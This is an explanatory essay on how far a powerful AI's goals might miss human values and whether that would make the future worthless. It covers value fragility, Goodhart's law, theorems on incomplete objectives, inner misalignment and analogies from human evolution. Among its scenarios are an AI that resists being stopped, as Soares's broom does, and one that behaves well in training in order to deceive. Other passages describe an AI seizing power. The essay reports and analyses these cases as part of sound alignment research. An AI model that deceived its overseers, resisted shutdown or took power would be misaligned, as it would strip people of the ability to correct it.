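# From near-miss to far-miss goals in the case for AI catastrophe

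## What it means for an AI's goals to miss narrowly or widely

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. A long-running argument in the field holds that if a machine far more capable than its makers has the wrong goals, it will take control of the future and leave nothing in it that people would value. Those who make this argument all expect the goals to be wrong, but they have varied in how wrong they expect them to be. Two imaginary machines illustrate the extremes.

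An AI's goals would miss narrowly if they included everything that humans want except novelty. It would still value happiness, love, knowledge and freedom. Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a case like this in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He and his colleague Nate Soares return to it in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that such an AI would steer toward a future in which the same "best" day repeats forever. An AI whose goals miss widely would pursue a pattern that no human cares about. The Alignment Forum's entry on the *Squiggle Maximizer* describes an AI that fills the universe with tiny molecular squiggles and destroys humanity along the way, because it uses up the resources that people need to live.

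The machine that doesn't value novelty is a near miss because its goal matches human values in most respects and is wrong or incomplete in a few. The squiggle maximizer is a far miss because its goal is only loosely related to human values, even if that goal produced good behaviour in training. Both scenarios end badly, but for different reasons, so evidence against one isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

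### Goals, search and training

Saying that a machine "wants" something means only that it reliably picks actions that lead to one sort of outcome over actions that lead to another, not that it feels anything. The usual way to make this exact is with a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and an agent that tries to make the score as high as possible. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a standard version. Each successive state of the world earns a number, later states count for somewhat less than earlier ones, and the sum is the score of the whole history. A history with a higher sum is better, and when the future is uncertain, a higher expected sum is better. The numbers can reward anything, including squiggles as well as joy.

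Optimization is the search for a high-scoring option, and it is strong when the search is thorough and the range of options is enormous. A flaw in a goal can matter much more when optimization is strong. Suppose a utility function scores each day by how good it is and adds up the scores, with no term for variety. If the AI may only choose among three timetables that its owners drew up, the missing term hardly matters, because the owners put some variety into all three. But if the AI may choose any sequence of days that physics allows, and one day scores higher than every other, then a century of that day alone scores higher than any other century. This repetition is the correct solution under the same function that gave good results with the timetables.

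In *An even deeper atheism*, Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes the general idea that a slightly wrong utility function may track the true one within a restricted space of options but diverge from it in a much larger space. He adds that this is not an airtight proof, since it still needs an explanation of when and why the two diverge.

In the older picture, a programmer writes out the machine's goal as a utility function, and the machine searches for actions that score well on it. If the goal lacks some value, it is because the programmer left it out.

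Developers of modern systems start with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable parameters. They let it act, score what it does, and adjust the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The finished network contains no line stating its purpose. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that a utility function expresses how good outcomes are, whereas reward is a cause that reshapes the network. His example is a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever inside the network led to that action, perhaps the recognition of trash and the habit of carrying it to cans. It need not produce a robot that wants the button pressed. Turner limits his argument mainly to certain common training methods and allows that some agents may come to value reward a little. Even if they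 do, rewarding tidiness is different from writing "maximize tidiness" into a machine.

The process can go wrong in two places, and most of the field now uses the names given to them in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). Outer misalignment means that the objective designers specify or reward is not what they want. Inner misalignment means that the trained system ends up pursuing something other than the objective it was trained on, though the paper defines this problem more narrowly, for networks that themselves search for high-scoring options. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a closely related distinction between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their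 answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Its example of misgeneralisation is an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

Outer and inner misalignment differ in where the error enters, and either can be a near miss or a far one. A designer who rewards nothing but minutes of video watched has made a huge outer error. A network might learn nearly everything its trainers rewarded but get one nuance wrong, which would be a slight inner error.

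### From different goals to a worthless future

Carlsmith has set out the case for catastrophe at length, with further premises about what it will be feasible and profitable to build. Stripped down, it has four steps:

1. The AI's goals differ from ours.
2. The AI gains the power to get what it most wants.
3. It optimizes hard for those goals.
4. The result is worthless by human standards.

The claim that an AI's goals will differ from human goals is almost trivial by itself. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) points out that a system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would already count as misaligned, yet nobody expects that error to end the world. The argument needs a reason to think that a difference in goals would lead to a worthless future, and its two middle steps, power and hard optimization, are not enough on their own.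 Power means that nobody can stop the machine, and hard optimization means that it will pursue its goals as far as they go. Both would be equally true of a machine that shared human goals exactly, and that machine would presumably build something wonderful.

The gap is closed by value fragility, the claim that strongly optimizing a slightly wrong set of values yields a future with little or no value by human standards. This claim is conditional, so it leaves open whether any AI will take power. Someone could accept it and think that no AI will ever be powerful enough to optimize the future in this way. Someone could also reject it and still dread a takeover by an AI that went on to build a fairly pleasant world to which nobody had agreed. The argument for catastrophe relies more on fragility when the AI's values start out closer to ours. It takes a substantial thesis to show that a future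 would be worthless because the AI's values lacked a taste for novelty, and less to show that a universe of squiggles would be no good to anyone.

People often mention fragility alongside the complexity of value, the claim that what humans care about has no short description. Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a reference article by Yudkowsky, measures the length of a description by the smallest program that could specify those values. In support, it quotes the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many people value for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, novelty and good reputation. Few of its items seem to be versions of the others. Fragility concerns what happens when part of the description is missing. Arbital's example is a 1,000-byte exact specification of worthwhile happiness. An AI that had only 950 of those bytes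 might produce none of the value, rather than 95% of it, because the missing bytes could be the ones that require a conscious being to be there to enjoy it.

Complexity and fragility are separate claims, and either can hold without the other. The LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* illustrates fragility with a phone number: dialling nine digits out of ten correctly does not connect the caller to someone 90% similar to the friend. But a phone number is very simple, despite being fragile. A photograph of a face takes far more information to describe, yet many of its pixels can change and everyone will still recognise the sitter. *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (Katja Grace, 2019) uses this same contrast. Grace agrees that neither a careful written description nor machine learning would capture human values exactly, but doubts that even the smallest error would lose everything. The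 stock examples delete an entire value, which she compares to describing a face and forgetting the nostrils, whereas the errors in a learned picture of a face mostly leave it looking like a face. If she is right, value is complex but perhaps not very fragile. Its complexity makes it likely that an AI's goals will differ from ours, but does not determine how much harm the difference would do.

### Three measures of the miss

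People use at least three scales to measure how far an AI's goals miss, though "near" and "far" suggest only one. Much confusion comes from measuring a miss on one scale and reporting it as if it were measured on another.

The most obvious way to compare an AI's goal with human values is by content, or how much the two overlap. The definitions of near miss and far miss use this comparison. Even here, "slight" can mean more than one thing. The machine without novelty lacks one value altogether, while the green-tea machine has every value but gets one weight a little wrong, and there is no obvious reason why the two errors should be equally dangerous. Thorstad thinks that the case for catastrophe requires far more than a slight error, and he describes two errors that might be enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", the AI assigns much less disvalue than it should to some kinds of human disempowerment.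 In "rapid swamping", it values some other goal so strongly that achievable progress on it outweighs that disvalue. Either could result from a single wrong weight in an otherwise familiar goal.

Behaviour in training, or how often the system does what people want while it is being trained, is a different measure and the easiest to take. Hubinger and colleagues use a toy example to show how little it can reveal about what the system's goal is. An agent learns to find its way through mazes to a door, and in training every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn identical scores, but they would behave differently in a maze with a blue door and red objects that are not doors. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, finds the same ambiguity in the training of chatbots, where the data often fit "do what helps the person" and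 "do what makes the person say it helped" equally well. People who make this point do not all expect the same hidden goal. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, note that rival theories of what AIs will come to want share the justification that an AI with any of these motives would behave in ways that training rewards.

Some definitions of misalignment describe behaviour, and others describe goals. Thorstad reports that Carlsmith defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives, while Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned when they are undesirable from a human perspective. People using different definitions can therefore agree on every fact about a system and disagree about whether it is misaligned.

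The last measure is the world the AI would choose if nothing held it back. Yudkowsky and Soares give this measure the most weight. They argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not therefore 95% nice, and that people will flourish under a superintelligence only if flourishing people are part of its "most preferred reachable outcome". This measure needs its own scale, and Marklund and colleagues supply something close to one. They score what an agent actually brings about, not what it would choose if unconstrained, but their reference points still work well enough here.

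One landmark, baseline value, is how things go by human standards if nobody deploys the AI. The other, orthogonal value, is the worth of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences, such as a world whose parts fall into place at random. Write B for baseline value and O for orthogonal value, and let η be a number from 0 to 1. An AI's performance V is then catastrophic to degree η if

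V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

When η is 0, the AI has only left things worse than they would have been without it, as a robot does when it knocks over a vase. When η is 1, it has wiped out all of the human world's advantage over an indifferent one. In the small grid world that Marklund and colleagues use to show the arithmetic, B is about 7.8 and O is exactly 0, so an AI that scored 3.9 or less would be catastrophic to degree one half.

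Orthogonal value is well above the worst case. Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with the building game Minecraft and a designer who is terrified of spiders. Blocks scattered at random will almost never form either the designer's ideal city or a city of giant spiders. A universe of squiggles belongs in the same region of the scale, because the machine that makes it has neither interest in people nor malice toward them. It is less clear where to put the endlessly repeated best day, since Carlsmith mentions friends whose values imply that repeating the best experience forever would be fine.

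Separating the three measures clarifies the disputed claims. Value fragility is the claim that, under strong optimization, a small difference in a goal's content leads to a large difference in the world the AI chooses. The worry about inner misalignment is that a system can behave almost as intended in training while the content of its goal is far from what was intended. The measures can also diverge in other ways. A clumsy system with excellent goals would do badly in training but choose a good world. An AI that wanted exactly one squiggle, and would not fight to protect it, would have a goal as alien as a squiggle maximizer's, but it might leave everything else alone.

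## The near-miss view of specified goals

In the older picture, a programmer writes out a goal and a machine searches for ways to achieve it. The best-known illustration is a story without an AI, Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). It imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time until a chosen outcome occurs. Its owner can also grade outcomes by giving each a different chance of a reset. If that chance is 99% when a coin lands heads and 1% when it lands tails, the odds shift to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The pump has no mind, and it makes highly graded futures likely by any route that physics permits.

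The owner, who uses a wheelchair, sees that their elderly mother is inside a burning building. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner holds up a photograph of her for it to match and has it grade futures by how far her body gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body rapidly away from the building. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, and it resets almost every future in which someone presses it. But a burning beam crushes the owner before they can reach the button, and the pump's grading doesn't penalise futures in which nobody presses it.

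If the owner had forbidden explosions, the mother could still have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. Further clauses could each rule out one more path, such as the walls crumbling, or the fire burning out before someone carries out her body. Yudkowsky points out that the owner objected to an explosion because they foresaw that it would kill her, not because they had a rule against explosions in mind. They wanted her alive, but also unburned, not traumatised, and still in touch with the people she knows. They would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though they would rather avoid it. Any of these preferences might matter for some route out of the building, and nobody can list the routes in advance. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

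The story is about how much information a goal has to contain. Yudkowsky stressed in a preface added in 2024 that it isn't about whether a machine could understand what the owner wanted. The wish for distance from the building also isn't quite a near miss, because distance has very little in common with what people want for their mothers. It looks close only because in ordinary rescues a person who is farther from the fire is usually safer. The patches bring the wish closer to what the owner wants, but Yudkowsky claims that the owner could go on patching for a very long time without making it safe.

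Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) named this kind of failure "perverse instantiation". A superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins. If its programmers forbid it to touch the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. Bostrom grants that the machine may understand that nobody meant this, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind.

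These wishes are all sweeping or desperate. In a 2017 talk at Google, Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky founded, used a more modest one, from the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version, Mickey writes a function that gives a good score for a full cauldron, and a program that looks for actions with a high expected score. The broom keeps fetching water even though it can get credit for only one full cauldron, which seems like a natural stopping point. When it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, it can still raise its expected score by becoming surer, since there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. It also resists anyone who tries to stop it, because stopping would make a full cauldron less likely. Soares concluded that maximizing an expected score makes even a bounded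 goal open-ended, so that small errors in it "will blow up".

If a full cauldron is worth one point, a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full can gain at most another thousandth of a point. It floods the workshop for so small a gain only because it loses no points for flooding. If Mickey had deducted a hundredth of a point for a wet floor, flooding the workshop would have lowered the broom's expected score. The damage comes from giving no weight to something Mickey cares about, and even a crude weight would have been much better than none. But Mickey would then have to think of everything else a determined broom might wreck, which is the same problem the pump owner faced.

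### A mind that lacks one value

A goal that leaves out almost nothing is a fairer test of the near-miss view. *Value is Fragile* describes a machine with such a goal. The missing value is what Yudkowsky calls boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over again. The machine's goal doesn't treat an experience as less valuable for having already happened, so the machine replays the best one until the end of time.

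Yudkowsky had argued eleven days earlier in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) that an intelligent agent doesn't need anything like human boredom in order to explore. Exploring is useful to almost any agent, since one that never tries anything new will never find anything better, but it uses up resources and its returns diminish. A machine that wanted only paperclips would at first put a lot of effort into finding better ways to make them. As the improvements dried up, it would search less, and it would spend the rest of time using the best method it had found. Evolution may have given people boredom to make them explore, but people now want novelty for its own sake. A mind that wants novelty only as a means will stop seeking it once it is no longer useful. Greater intelligence wouldn't make that mind value novelty for its own sake, and the mind would have no reason to want to.

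Yudkowsky describes two other minds of this sort. One has all the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels as though it has made a great discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. The other makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so the universe it builds has nobody in it to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether the second kind of mind is possible.

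Yudkowsky claims in the essay that more than one such omission would, by itself, leave the future with no value. He adds a qualification that people tend to forget: "Not every single blow will shatter all value". On this view, only some small errors are fatal, so expecting catastrophe also requires an estimate of how likely an AI's errors are to be the fatal kind. Yudkowsky's examples can't provide that estimate, because he picked them for being fatal.

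### Why a small error might grow

The general question can be put in symbols. Let U be the true utility function, let Ũ be the flawed one that the AI has, and let W be the set of worlds that the AI is able to bring about. The AI chooses the world w̃ that scores highest on Ũ. The loss is then the difference between the best that anyone could have done and what the AI did:

loss = max U(w) − U(w̃), with the maximum taken over every w in W.

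If the flawed function is nearly right about every world in W, the loss is small. If U and Ũ never differ by more than ε, the loss can't exceed 2ε however hard the AI optimizes, because at worst Ũ overrates the world the AI chooses by ε and underrates the truly best world by ε. Fragility therefore requires at least one reachable world that the two functions score very differently, even if they agree about every world anyone has seen so far. The goal without boredom is a near miss in content and gives sensible scores to most ordinary weeks, but it gives its top score to a future that most people would find worthless, and the AI will choose that future.

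The usual explanation for why the disagreement appears there is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people start aiming at it. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law. The relevant one is extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy that correlates with the true goal in ordinary cases stops doing so at extreme values. For example, a gardener who waters sparingly will notice that plants do better with more water, but someone who took "more water" as the goal and could divert a river would drown the garden.

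This goes beyond the familiar point that imperfect proxies disappoint. Suppose a proxy score is the true value plus random noise, that both follow normal distributions centred on zero, and that they are independent. The expected true value of an option with proxy score p is then

E[U | Ũ = p] = p × σ²(U) / (σ²(U) + σ²(noise)),

where σ² is the variance. If the two variances are equal, an option that scores 10 is worth 5 on average, and one that scores 100 is worth 50. The winner is always worse than it looked, but a harder search still finds better options. For value to collapse, the relation between proxy and goal has to change at the extremes. Carlsmith spells out how far the argument needs to go: in a large enough space of possibilities, a maximal score on the slightly wrong function would be no evidence at all about the true one, so one should expect only the average value of a point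 picked at random. That is a much stronger assumption than a weakening correlation. Carlsmith has seen nothing closer to a formal argument for fragility.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has given a reason to expect trouble at the extremes. When an objective depends on only some of the variables in a system, he observes, an optimizer will often set the others to extreme values, and if people care about one of those, the solution may be highly undesirable. Soares quoted this in the 2017 talk. He and Yudkowsky quote it again in their 2025 online material, on the page *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*

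An optimizer changes variables that its objective ignores because variables compete for money, space and energy, so less of one can mean more of another. Suppose a machine manages a farm for wheat alone. A hedgerow occupies soil that could grow another row of wheat, so the machine removes it, and then removes every other hedge for the same reason. If the hedges stood on bare rock, removing them would yield no extra wheat and the machine would leave them in place. Russell's "often" allows for such cases.

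Yudkowsky and Soares support the point with the linear programming theorem that a linear function over a convex polygon reaches its maximum at a corner. For example, if a town planner must divide ten acres between homes and parks, and scores an acre of homes at 3 points and an acre of parks at 2.9, then turning an acre of park into homes always gains a tenth of a point. The best plan therefore has no parks, even though an acre of park scores almost as much as an acre of homes. They say that a similar result tends to hold in more general settings, because many optimization problems resemble this one. They also think that practically every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, since it would have options that no human or AI has had before.

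The linear case supports fragility less than it appears to. Suppose the residents value homes at 3 points an acre and parks at 3.1. A planner who makes a small error and builds only homes gets the use of every acre wrong, yet the residents still end up with 30 of a possible 31 points. An extreme plan isn't necessarily bad, but it becomes a disaster if the residents' values are curved, so that they would miss the last park far more than the first. A planner whose scoring rule was curved in the same way would not have given all the land to one use. If the score were the square root of the area of homes plus the square root of the area of parks, the best plan would have five acres of each. Diminishing returns of this kind protect whatever the rule includes, but not a school that it leaves out.

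### What an omission costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about such omissions. In their model, a human's true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each of L attributes of the world. Limited resources are represented by a constraint function C, which is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy utility that increases with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the rest. The robot then changes the world until the proxy reaches its maximum, or keeps increasing it without limit.

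Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that counts toward its score, and score higher, so the state would not have been final. Russell's "often" becomes "always" here because the theorem assumes that every attribute draws on the same limited resources.

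Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such a state may not be bad for the human, but their second theorem gives the condition under which it must be. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact. Here, that means no attribute can increase or decrease without limit while the state remains feasible and at least as good as u. When the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually bring true utility down to u or lower, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. Since u can be arbitrarily low, there is no limit to the eventual loss. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, a robot could maximize some incomplete proxy while true utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

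The condition excludes goods that can replace each other without limit. Suppose that utility is the sum of two attributes and that the constraint holds that sum to ten. A robot could then keep raising one attribute and lowering the other forever, and the human would lose nothing because the total would stay at ten. Few people would accept unlimited trades between, say, food and friendship, so the condition isn't outlandish.

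Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers reward only revenue, which is easy to measure, and engagement quality. They leave out diversity and also well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, eventually below where it started. The same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

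How far the total falls depends on how low each attribute can go. The best state gives 5 to each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, the robot finishes with about 7.1 on each of the two rewarded attributes and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. That is a loss of just under 30%, so the outcome is bad but far from worthless. The loss in the theorem is unlimited because the theorem allows an omitted attribute to fall as low as necessary.

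Yudkowsky's examples reach a worthless future in a different way. Suppose the value of the recommendation system were the product of its four attributes instead of their sum. The best state would be worth 625, and the robot's final state would be worth nothing, since two of the factors are zero. Someone who calls an endless series of perfect days worthless because they are all the same is treating variety as a factor in such a product. Others may think the repeated day would be a bit worse than a varied life but still very good, which treats variety as one term in a sum. No theorem about optimization can settle who is right, because they disagree about what is good. Much of the disagreement over fragility may be of this kind.

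All the harm in the model comes from optimizing a fixed proxy. The robot can raise true utility despite the incomplete specification if its objective also requires it to leave the other attributes roughly as they are, or if the human can regularly revise the proxy in response to what has happened.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that designers can't escape the problem by learning an objective from data instead of writing it by hand. It treats both a handwritten score and a neural network fitted to human choices as proxies that carry some number of bits of information about what the designer wants. The designer has to supply that information without knowing what the agent will discover about its environment. The paper gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies a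 prohibitively large number of bits.

In their model, incompetent agents are safe. A humanoid robot with an untrained network controlling its joints will just fall over. If a superintelligent robot instead maximized the output of an untrained network, it would do all it could to turn the world into whatever that network scored highly, and the result might look like nothing anyone has seen. They also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can make it useful as well as harmless, even with a flawed objective. The results depend on the objective being fixed and scoring only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about, so they don't cover an objective that scores an agent for imitating human actions.

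Of the two papers, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's bears more directly on near misses, because its theorem holds even if the proxy leaves out only one attribute in a thousand. But the theorem doesn't cover a proxy that includes every attribute and gets some of their weights or boundaries slightly wrong. Those are the errors one would expect from a system that learned its values from a great many examples.

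### Learned faces

Grace has errors of this kind in mind when she compares learned values to learned pictures of faces. She expects a network that has learned what human flourishing looks like across many scenarios to come much closer to human values than a handwritten description would. But she isn't sure that handwritten descriptions are hopeless. Someone writes the standard stories by spending an hour imagining how a more careless person might slip up. If a hundred people spent a hundred years on a detailed description of a good future, they might come fairly close.

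In the long discussion of Grace's essay, the most popular reply was that "close" has no fixed meaning. Two descriptions of a good future may seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in the terms a network uses internally, and an error that is tiny in the network's terms could be a disaster for us. Grace's defenders pointed out that the same worry would apply to vision and speech, where machine learning works well even though every simple rule for measuring similarity is fragile. The other side answered that a network can predict images accurately without representing them as people do, and that nobody had a way to check whether a network's concepts matched human ones. This part of the argument ended with one side wanting to predict what would probably happen and the other holding that a system nobody could verify was no use for safety, even if it was likely to turn out well.

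Other critics accepted that networks draw good faces but denied that this was the relevant test. A generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI with a learned goal would look for whatever scored highest on that goal. The corresponding test is to search for the image that a network rates as most facelike. When researchers run searches like this on vision networks, they often get noise and strange fine-grained patterns that strongly activate the network but look like nothing to a person. In the loss formula, good samples show that U and Ũ agree about likely pictures, but guaranteeing a small loss requires agreement about all pictures. This seems to be the most damaging reply to Grace. It doesn't defend the original examples, though, because they were about a description that leaves out something vital, and learned models of faces don't leave out features such as nostrils.

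It also matters whether the network is still learning. The image searches exploit a frozen network, but an AI that kept improving its grasp of human values as its abilities grew might correct an error before it had the power to exploit it. Even one of Grace's defenders thought, without much confidence, that things were reasonably likely to go badly if the AI's values froze while its abilities kept growing.

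Faces may also be an unusually easy case, because people are excellent at judging whether a picture shows one. They are much worse at judging whether an unfamiliar kind of world would be good to live in. A network trained on their judgements could learn their mistakes too, and those mistakes would be hard to find because the people checking the network would make the same ones.

*In Praise of Boredom* contains an example closer to the errors Grace has in mind. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who do dislike repetition but who count a video game as new whenever its pixels change to a slightly different shade. They would spend their whole civilization playing what humans would consider one game. The example shows that a goal can include the right value and still go badly wrong if that value is applied to the wrong distinctions. It is less clear that machine learning would produce this particular mistake,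 since people get tired of a game even if its colours change, and a large record of human behaviour would contain plenty of evidence of that.

Grace gives more weight to a different assumption, that an AI will take over suddenly and keep whatever values it has at that moment. If AI instead becomes a large part of the world's systems while people can still modify and replace it, the outcome depends on how fast they correct its errors compared with how fast its influence grows. She notes that many individuals, companies and political processes already have aims that diverge from broad human values, and that laws and social pressure push back against them. An imperfect AI might be no worse than these. Once people could no longer correct it, its values might be good enough to produce a future they would recognise as wonderful, though not the best they could have imagined. Grace considers all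 this an empirical question, and her quick judgement is that it doesn't obviously look bad.

This is consistent with value fragility as a conditional claim about an AI that optimizes a fixed set of wrong values to the limit, since an AI that people keep correcting doesn't do that. But it makes the claim less useful as a forecast. One reply to Grace accepted much of the argument for AIs whose goals training keeps close to the intended ones, but not for an AI that behaves well in training to deceive people. Training wouldn't move that AI's real goal toward the intended one, so the two could be far apart.

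### Fragile to what?

Alex Turner, who wrote the essay on reward discussed earlier, reviewed this debate and concluded that people were arguing about an incomplete question. He treats fragility as how much the value of the final outcome changes when something at the start changes. The fragility of value is therefore undefined until someone specifies what is altered and how events unfold from there, just as an engineer can't say how fragile a bridge is without knowing whether to worry about wind, floods or heavy lorries.

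There is no reason to expect that altering the utility function of an agent that maximizes expected utility would have similar effects to altering the training of a network that is learning about human values. The type of agent also matters. A quantilizer, which chooses at random from among its better options instead of always taking the very best, would be much less likely than a maximizer with the same flawed utility function to land on the one bizarre world where the function fails. Two people could therefore agree exactly on how far an AI's values are from human values and still disagree about whether value is fragile, if one imagines a maximizer that takes over in a day and the other imagines many imperfect systems that people gradually correct. Some participants wanted to keep those scenarios out of the definition and ask only which differences between U and Ũ lead to large losses,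 but someone would still have to specify which worlds are in W.

Turner also thinks that critics misread Yudkowsky's 2009 essay. He takes its main claim to be that a good future has to come from something that steers toward human values, whether an AI, humanity or anything else, because most goals can be pursued without creating the arrangements of matter that people care about. That claim doesn't depend on anyone building a maximizer with an almost perfect utility function. This reading makes the thesis more plausible but weaker as an argument against an AI that is nearly right, since such an AI would already be steering by most human values.

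Carlsmith takes fragility seriously but complains that its supporters haven't worked out when it should hold. He thinks that neither the well-known examples nor the abstract arguments, including Russell's remark, currently specify those conditions. An easy counterexample is an agent that wants at least one paperclip, which would be satisfied with a universe optimized by an agent that wants as many as possible. A harder case is an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly skewed ideas of what those words mean. Carlsmith finds it unclear how much optimization, and in what circumstances, would make such an AI act very differently from one that had the ideas right.

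## The far-miss view of trained goals

The newer argument for catastrophe starts from the fact that nobody writes down the goal of a trained neural network, so there is no list of values that could be missing one. According to this argument, training selects a system for its behaviour, a great many motives could produce the same behaviour, and whichever motives the system happens to acquire will have little to do with human values once it is powerful enough to act on them freely.

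Hubinger and colleagues introduced much of this argument's vocabulary in 2019, including the terms "inner misalignment" and "mesa-optimizer". A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that itself searches through options and judges them by its own standard. Training will keep any such standard that leads to high scores.

In 2022 Yudkowsky made inner misalignment part of a much bleaker case when he published a list of reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a later edition of that list. He claims that even very hard training on an exact and simple target doesn't create a mind that aims at that target, and he cites human evolution as the only known case. One LessWrong reader of *AGI Ruin* guessed that Yudkowsky had learned little from the 2019 paper, since it described something he already called "demons".

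In his list, Yudkowsky sets a lower bar than perfect goals or exactly human values. He would settle for a system that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, and he expects current methods to fall short of even that. He doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, they have to succeed on the first attempt that really matters, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

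Chapters 4 and 5 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* present the argument to general readers. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence pursue any chosen goal, so it makes no difference who builds it. *IABIED Book Review*, a long assessment of the book's arguments, points out that they aren't mainly worried about villains or a careless choice of training objective.

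### One behaviour, many motives

Training acts on motives only through the behaviour they produce. In the coin game and the mazes with red doors, the training data fitted more than one motive, a problem that Hubinger and colleagues call unidentifiability. The training process may also favour goals that are simpler to represent, in which case it would favour a crude stand-in over the intended goal when both fit the data equally well.

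More varied training would help. If the coin had sometimes been elsewhere during training, an agent that only ran to the usual spot would have lost points. But each variation rules out only the motives it tests, and developers can't test an AI in situations they can't foresee or safely create.

Training may also produce a mind with many competing drives rather than a single wrong goal. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Rob Bensinger of MIRI, responds to the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the book. Bensinger argues that selecting for success tends to create minds with many internal forces, which happen to balance at the point where the mind does well in training. A chatbot might, for example, acquire urges to agree, to sound sure of itself and to finish quickly, along with an aversion to certain topics. On the questions its trainers ask, these might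 balance so that its answers are helpful, even though no part of the chatbot aims to help anyone. If a new situation strengthens one urge or fails to trigger another, nothing will pull the behaviour back toward helpfulness.

A near-miss AI would still have reasons to help people wherever its missing value didn't matter. The imagined chatbot never had those reasons.

Bensinger thinks that current systems already look like a mess of conflicting drives, and that companies' repairs cover up problems without removing their causes. He gives the example of a model that researchers have painstakingly gotten to behave well, but that misbehaves when users start talking to it in Portuguese. That failure would show that the repair was narrow, but not what the model's goals were, since a model with mostly decent motives and patchy training might fail in the same way.

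The number of drives matters to the book's argument. In chapter 5, Yudkowsky and Soares reason that if an AI has a huge mix of preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, so the AI can always do slightly better by using more matter and energy. If an AI had 100 drives, each with an independent 5% chance of being open-ended, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

With a single drive, it would be 5%. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith accepts that current methods may well produce strange motives, but notes that a strange mind need not have many of them. It might care only about its own odd version of reward. He adds that an open-ended drive gives an AI some reason to seize power, though its other motives or the risk of failure could outweigh it.

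### Ice cream, sucralose and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution to show how selection for one thing can produce a desire for another. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on copies of its genes through its own offspring or other relatives. The book imagines two aliens who try to predict what humans will want. One reasons that because evolution selects only for fitness, humans will care only about fitness, so they will eat only what nourishes them and have sex only to produce children. The other expects humans to acquire various drives that used to go along with fitness, such as a liking for tasty food and love for their families. This alien correctly predicts that humans will go on caring about those things, and not about fitness, even after they learn what fitness is.

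People like ice cream, which combines more sugar and fat than their distant ancestors would have found in almost any food. Ice cream still contains calories, so the link between taste and nourishment is weaker but remains. Sucralose removes that link by providing sweetness without the calories. Contraception similarly separates sex from reproduction, and the people who use it know that sex evolved for reproduction, but learning what selection favoured didn't make them want it.

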